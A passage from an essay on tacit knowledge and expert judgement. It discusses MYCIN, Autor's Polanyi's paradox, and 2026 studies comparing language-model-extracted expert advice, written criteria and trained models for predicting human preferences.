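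Engineers came to call this problem the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. Interviews took a lot of experts' time, and experts might leave out the cues they relied on most or give wrong ones. The rules also needed updating whenever the field changed. MYCIN performed well in tests, but its builders never carried out their plan to try it on hospital wards, and they stopped work on its rules for infectious diseases in 1978. They attributed this to having learned how hard it was to introduce such a program into hospitals.

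### Polanyi's paradox

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014), the economist David Autor used the same difficulty to explain which jobs computers had taken over. He observed that a programmer must fully understand the steps of a task before writing a program to do it, so computers replaced people in bookkeeping and clerical work, where the steps are explicit, but not in work that relies on judgement and common sense. Autor called the obstacle *Polanyi's paradox*, after Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell.

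Autor described two ways of dealing with it. One is to simplify the surroundings until a machine can work in them. In some of Amazon's warehouses, for example, robots carry whole shelves to workers, who pick out the goods because robots could not handle so many different objects. An admissions office does something similar when a reader turns each essay into a rating that a formula can use.

The other way is machine learning, which Autor called an "end-run" around the paradox. Suppose the admissions office has 50,000 old essays with its readers' ratings. A program predicts the rating of one essay, compares its prediction with the reader's rating, and slightly adjusts its internal weights to reduce the error. It repeats this for all the essays, usually several times. The office then tests the program on essays it wasn't trained on. If certain phrases make readers suspect a paid coach and lower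 their ratings, the weights will reflect those phrases, even if no reader could name them.

Unlike a model of the judge, a learned model does not need an analyst to choose and code the cues first, so it is a third option beside experts and scoring rules. But it also copies the readers' systematic mistakes unless the office trains it on how the students later performed.

In 2014 Autor thought the challenge of replacing people in tasks that require judgement remained "immense". His examples of tasks that people understand only tacitly included developing a hypothesis, which language models now do routinely.

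### Advice drawn from tutors' replies

A learned model normally stores what it learns in its weights, but a language model can also read examples of experts' work and describe what the experts seem to be doing. Cho, Funk and colleagues tested whether such descriptions help beginners more than the experts' own accounts do in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026).

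Cho and colleagues used real conversations between maths tutors and pupils in the first five years of school. Each conversation ended with a pupil's mistake and was paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Other researchers had already interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step framework. Cho and colleagues instead gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of steps. It produced eight steps, including beginning by acknowledging the pupil's effort.

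They then recruited five groups of 100 Americans with no experience of maths tutoring. Each person saw the same three examples of expert replies, received one kind of guidance or none, and replied to five pupils' mistakes. After excluding people who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o score the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The table shows how far each group's average score fell below the experts' average for the same mistakes.

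| Guidance | People | Points below the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing the conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Three steps GPT-4o drew from the conversations | 94 | 0.46 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| Steps GPT-4o drew from the conversations, with no limit on their number | 91 | −0.09 |

People who received the unrestricted steps from the conversations scored 0.52 points higher than those who received the experts' framework, and 0.93 points higher than those with no guidance. Their average was slightly above the experts', but the difference could be due to chance. The comparison with the unguided group slightly overstates the benefit of the steps, because the exclusions removed only one person from that group and between 6 and 15 from each of the others.

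The experts' framework scored lower mainly on caring, by 0.82 points. The difference in usefulness was small enough to be due to chance. About 60 per cent of the replies from the most successful group began with a remark such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40 per cent of replies from people whose steps GPT-4o had written without seeing the conversations. A novice can easily learn to begin this way, and it may well encourage a child, but Cho and colleagues did not measure whether any pupil learned more maths.

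The result could also be biased because GPT-4o graded replies that were based on its own advice. As a check, eight people with experience of tutoring maths rated 40 replies. The rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's was .79 for caring and .54 for usefulness, so GPT-4o's grades were more reliable for caring, the quality that improved. Scores from Grok, a model from another company, showed a similar pattern.

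It is less clear that GPT-4o had uncovered knowledge the experts could not state. Their framework already mentioned encouraging and motivating the pupil, but only as options in lists of ten. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, using either the steps from the conversations or general teaching tips from two college websites. Replies based on the tips scored about as well overall, although those based on the steps were more useful. Much of the advice had therefore already been written down. The experts may have failed to stress it because it seemed obvious to them.

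The layout of the advice mattered too. When GPT-4o had to fit what it drew from the conversations into three steps, its advice worked no better than the experts' framework. The nine steps it wrote without the conversations also did no better, so a longer list alone was not enough. Each group received only one version of its guidance, so some of the differences may reflect that version's wording. The experiment is still good evidence that examples of experts' work can produce better training material than interviews, at least for improving how a reply sounds.

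### How much written criteria leave out

GPT-4o's steps could pass on only what words can express. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much people's judgements contain beyond that. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, all made for other purposes, such as reviewers' decisions on research papers and readers' votes for stories on the website Reddit. From these they made 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, and compared three kinds of predictor:

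- *Programs* run fixed checks on the text, such as its length or whether a piece of code passes its tests.
- *Written criteria* add qualities that people can describe, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles. A language model scores each text on each criterion, and another model learns how to combine the scores.
- A *trained model* learns directly from the texts and people's choices. In some versions it also receives the scores on the criteria.

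Spangher and colleagues took criteria from a collection of more than 53,000 that people had written for rubrics, professional guidance and online communities. They also used language models to propose new criteria based on texts for which the existing list gave the wrong judgement.

They measured accuracy as the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores .5. For votes on Reddit stories, the written criteria reached .665 and the trained model .792. The criteria therefore captured (.665 − .5) / (.792 − .5), or about 57 per cent, of what the trained model could predict beyond guessing. The remaining 43 per cent is the gap between what a model can learn from examples and what the criteria express. Calculated in the same way, the shares for other tasks vary widely:

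| What the predictors had to predict | Programs | Written criteria | Trained model | Share captured by criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for Reddit stories | .609 | .665 | .792 | 57% |
| Citations of research papers | .695 | .724 | .888 | 58% |
| Acceptance of papers by a conference | Not reported | .668 | .777 | 61% |
| Choice of papers for special presentation | .531 | .589 | .639 | 64% |
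| Votes for answers to maths questions | .575 | .640 | .688 | 74% |
| Votes for jokes | .634 | .721 | .760 | 85% |
| Whether an agency answered a public comment | .711 | .791 | .832 | 88% |
| Votes for answers to programming questions | .638 | .710 | .728 | 92% |
| Placement of articles on news homepages | .643 | .729 | .740 | 95% |

The gaps are largest in creative writing and peer review, but not in every task in those fields. For the Wigleaf Top 50, a list of very short stories chosen by editors, the criteria did slightly better than the trained model (.605 against .593). Across all fields, the criteria captured the largest share of what the trained model could predict for selections by editors and juries, and the smallest share for the votes of large groups. This pattern fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, but fits poorly with some professionals' claim that experts' judgements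 are especially hard to put into words. However, selections by editors and juries were also the hardest to predict by any method, which left less for a trained model to find.

### What the gap might contain

A trained model may outperform the criteria because it has learned something irrelevant to quality. Spangher and colleagues looked for irrelevant signals, such as fashionable vocabulary in research papers and the position of an answer on a web page, and removed their influence from the trained model's scores. Its accuracy on Reddit stories fell from .792 to .737, still well above the criteria. Its accuracy on paper acceptance fell from .777 to .654, slightly below the criteria. The trained model stayed ahead in only three of 13 tasks. The test is harsh because it also removes the influence of real quality that accompanies an irrelevant signal, but it makes the result for stories much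 more convincing than the result for acceptance.

The other two peer-review gaps are uncertain for a different reason. When Spangher and colleagues stopped searching for criteria, they estimated that further searching could still improve the predictions considerably. They also did not ask any expert in the field to write a rubric, and an experienced reviewer might include a criterion that their search missed.

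The researchers do not equate the gap with tacit knowledge, because they found it by ruling out other explanations and could not rule out all of them. The gap also measures agreement with people's preferences, so a model that predicted every acceptance correctly would accept the same bad papers as the reviewers. Citations come closer to an independent outcome, but they measure attention as well as quality. The study is strong evidence that a machine can learn from choices nobody has explained, but it provides little evidence about whether those choices were right.

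The trained model had not learned everything the reviewers knew. Using abstracts and basic information about the papers, it predicted acceptance with an accuracy of .777. The average recommendation from half of a paper's reviewers was more accurate, at .881.

### Grading by a list or as a whole

Developers of language models often have other models grade answers against a list of criteria. Spangher and colleagues compared such a grader with their trained model on sets of texts from which people had already chosen a winner. Each method picked the text it ranked highest, and the trained model picked the winner more often in 13 of the 16 tasks. When the two picked different papers in the citations task, the trained model's pick was the winner 4.4 times as often as the grader's. The ratio was 2.1 for acceptance of papers, 1.5 for Reddit stories and 1.3 for special presentations.

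This comparison does not show whether an overall mark from an AI grader would be better than marks on a rubric. The trained model had learned from thousands of past choices in the same task, whereas a teacher who asks a language model for an overall mark has given it no such training.

Marks for separate criteria can also look more informative than they are. In a task about prizes for answers to maths questions, Spangher and colleagues replaced the language model that scored the criteria with six others in turn. The accuracy of the combined predictions hardly changed, ranging from .700 to .723. But the replacements often scored individual criteria differently from the original model. For a typical criterion, the rank correlation with the original's scores was only .16 to .45, depending on the replacement. The total can still be useful because errors on separate criteria partly cancel out,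 but the individual marks would be poor reasons to give a student, who might lose marks for "elegance" under one grader and gain them under another.

People have similar trouble applying written criteria. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors using the same written code disagreed 60 per cent of the time about identical conditions. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

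Lists of criteria can also favour texts that satisfy the list. In another test, Spangher and colleagues had language models write stories, then used the criteria and the trained model to rank them alongside stories by people. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria ranked a scene between a master and an apprentice first, with full marks for rising tension and none for voice. The trained model's top-ranked story was a quiet first-person account with the opposite marks. Each method ranked the other's top story about tenth of 22. No readers judged the generated stories, so the test cannot show which was better. But if a developer used the criteria to train a story-writing model, its stories would probably have more plot and less voice.

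### What never reaches the record

Experts don't have to explain their judgements when a system learns from examples, but the data must still contain the relevant cues. Spangher and colleagues compared transcripts of 36 sketches that aired on *Saturday Night Live*, an American comedy programme, with transcripts of 36 that the programme cut after the dress rehearsal. Neither computer programs nor written criteria could distinguish the two groups. With only 72 sketches, the test could have missed a modest difference, but the decisions probably depended on the performances and the audience, which transcripts leave out.

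Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, argues more generally that experts sense early signs of trouble that rarely enter documents or logs, and that current AI handles this part of expertise poorly. Yuan offers no data, but the neonatal nurses are a good example. A model trained on blood tests and temperature charts could not learn that a baby who usually cries when lifted has stopped crying, unless a person or a microphone recorded it. The restriction in step 3 therefore still applies in a weaker form, since a machine can use a cue that nobody has stated, but only if it has been recorded.

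### Judgements that nobody can read

MYCIN could show doctors the rules behind its advice. Each rule was a separate statement, so a specialist who thought one was wrong could change it. A learned model stores what it has learned across millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can point to one of them as the reason for a low mark. Asking a language model to explain its verdict does not solve this, because the explanation may be as unreliable as the shoppers' reasons for choosing stockings.

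In return, the institution gains consistency. A fixed model can give an essay the same score on Monday morning and Friday afternoon, and it remains available after an experienced reader retires. But its mistakes are consistent too, so if every college used the same model, they would all misjudge the same applicants. Victorian actuaries similarly feared that uniform rules would produce "uniform errors."

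Some of those mistakes can be absurd. Spangher and colleagues prepared data from the *New Yorker* magazine's caption contest, in which readers write captions for a cartoon and editors choose three finalists. An early model separated finalists from other entries with an accuracy of .996. It relied on quotation marks, which were curly in the magazine's copies of the finalists and straight or missing in the other entries. Accuracy fell to .730 after a first round of cleaning, and the researchers later found other punctuation differences that also distinguished the finalists. Anyone reading a list of MYCIN's rules would have spotted a rule about quotation marks at once, whereas here the warning was a suspiciously high score.

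Neither expert judgement nor a learned model is open to inspection, but the model is easier to test. A college can run 1,000 essays through a model, change only the applicants' names, and run them again to see whether the scores change. It can't do the same with human readers, because it can't make them forget the first reading. Such tests can reveal a bias that no reader would admit to or even notice.

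A rejected applicant may find it harder to challenge a learned model than a scoring rule. If an applicant loses ten points under a rule because the office recorded the wrong grade, they can point to the error and have it corrected. An applicant who gets a low score from a learned model may not know what to dispute, and evidence that the model is accurate on average does not show that their score is right.

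An institution can estimate how much predictive accuracy it would lose by replacing a trained model with written criteria that people can read and dispute. An editor arranging a news homepage would lose little, since written criteria captured 95 per cent of what the trained model could predict. A website ranking stories by readers' tastes would lose much more, but its writers need a reason less than a prisoner who has been refused parole does. A parole board would have to test the criteria and the model against later offences instead of its own past decisions, because a model that predicts those decisions more accurately might only be better at repeating the board's mistakes.
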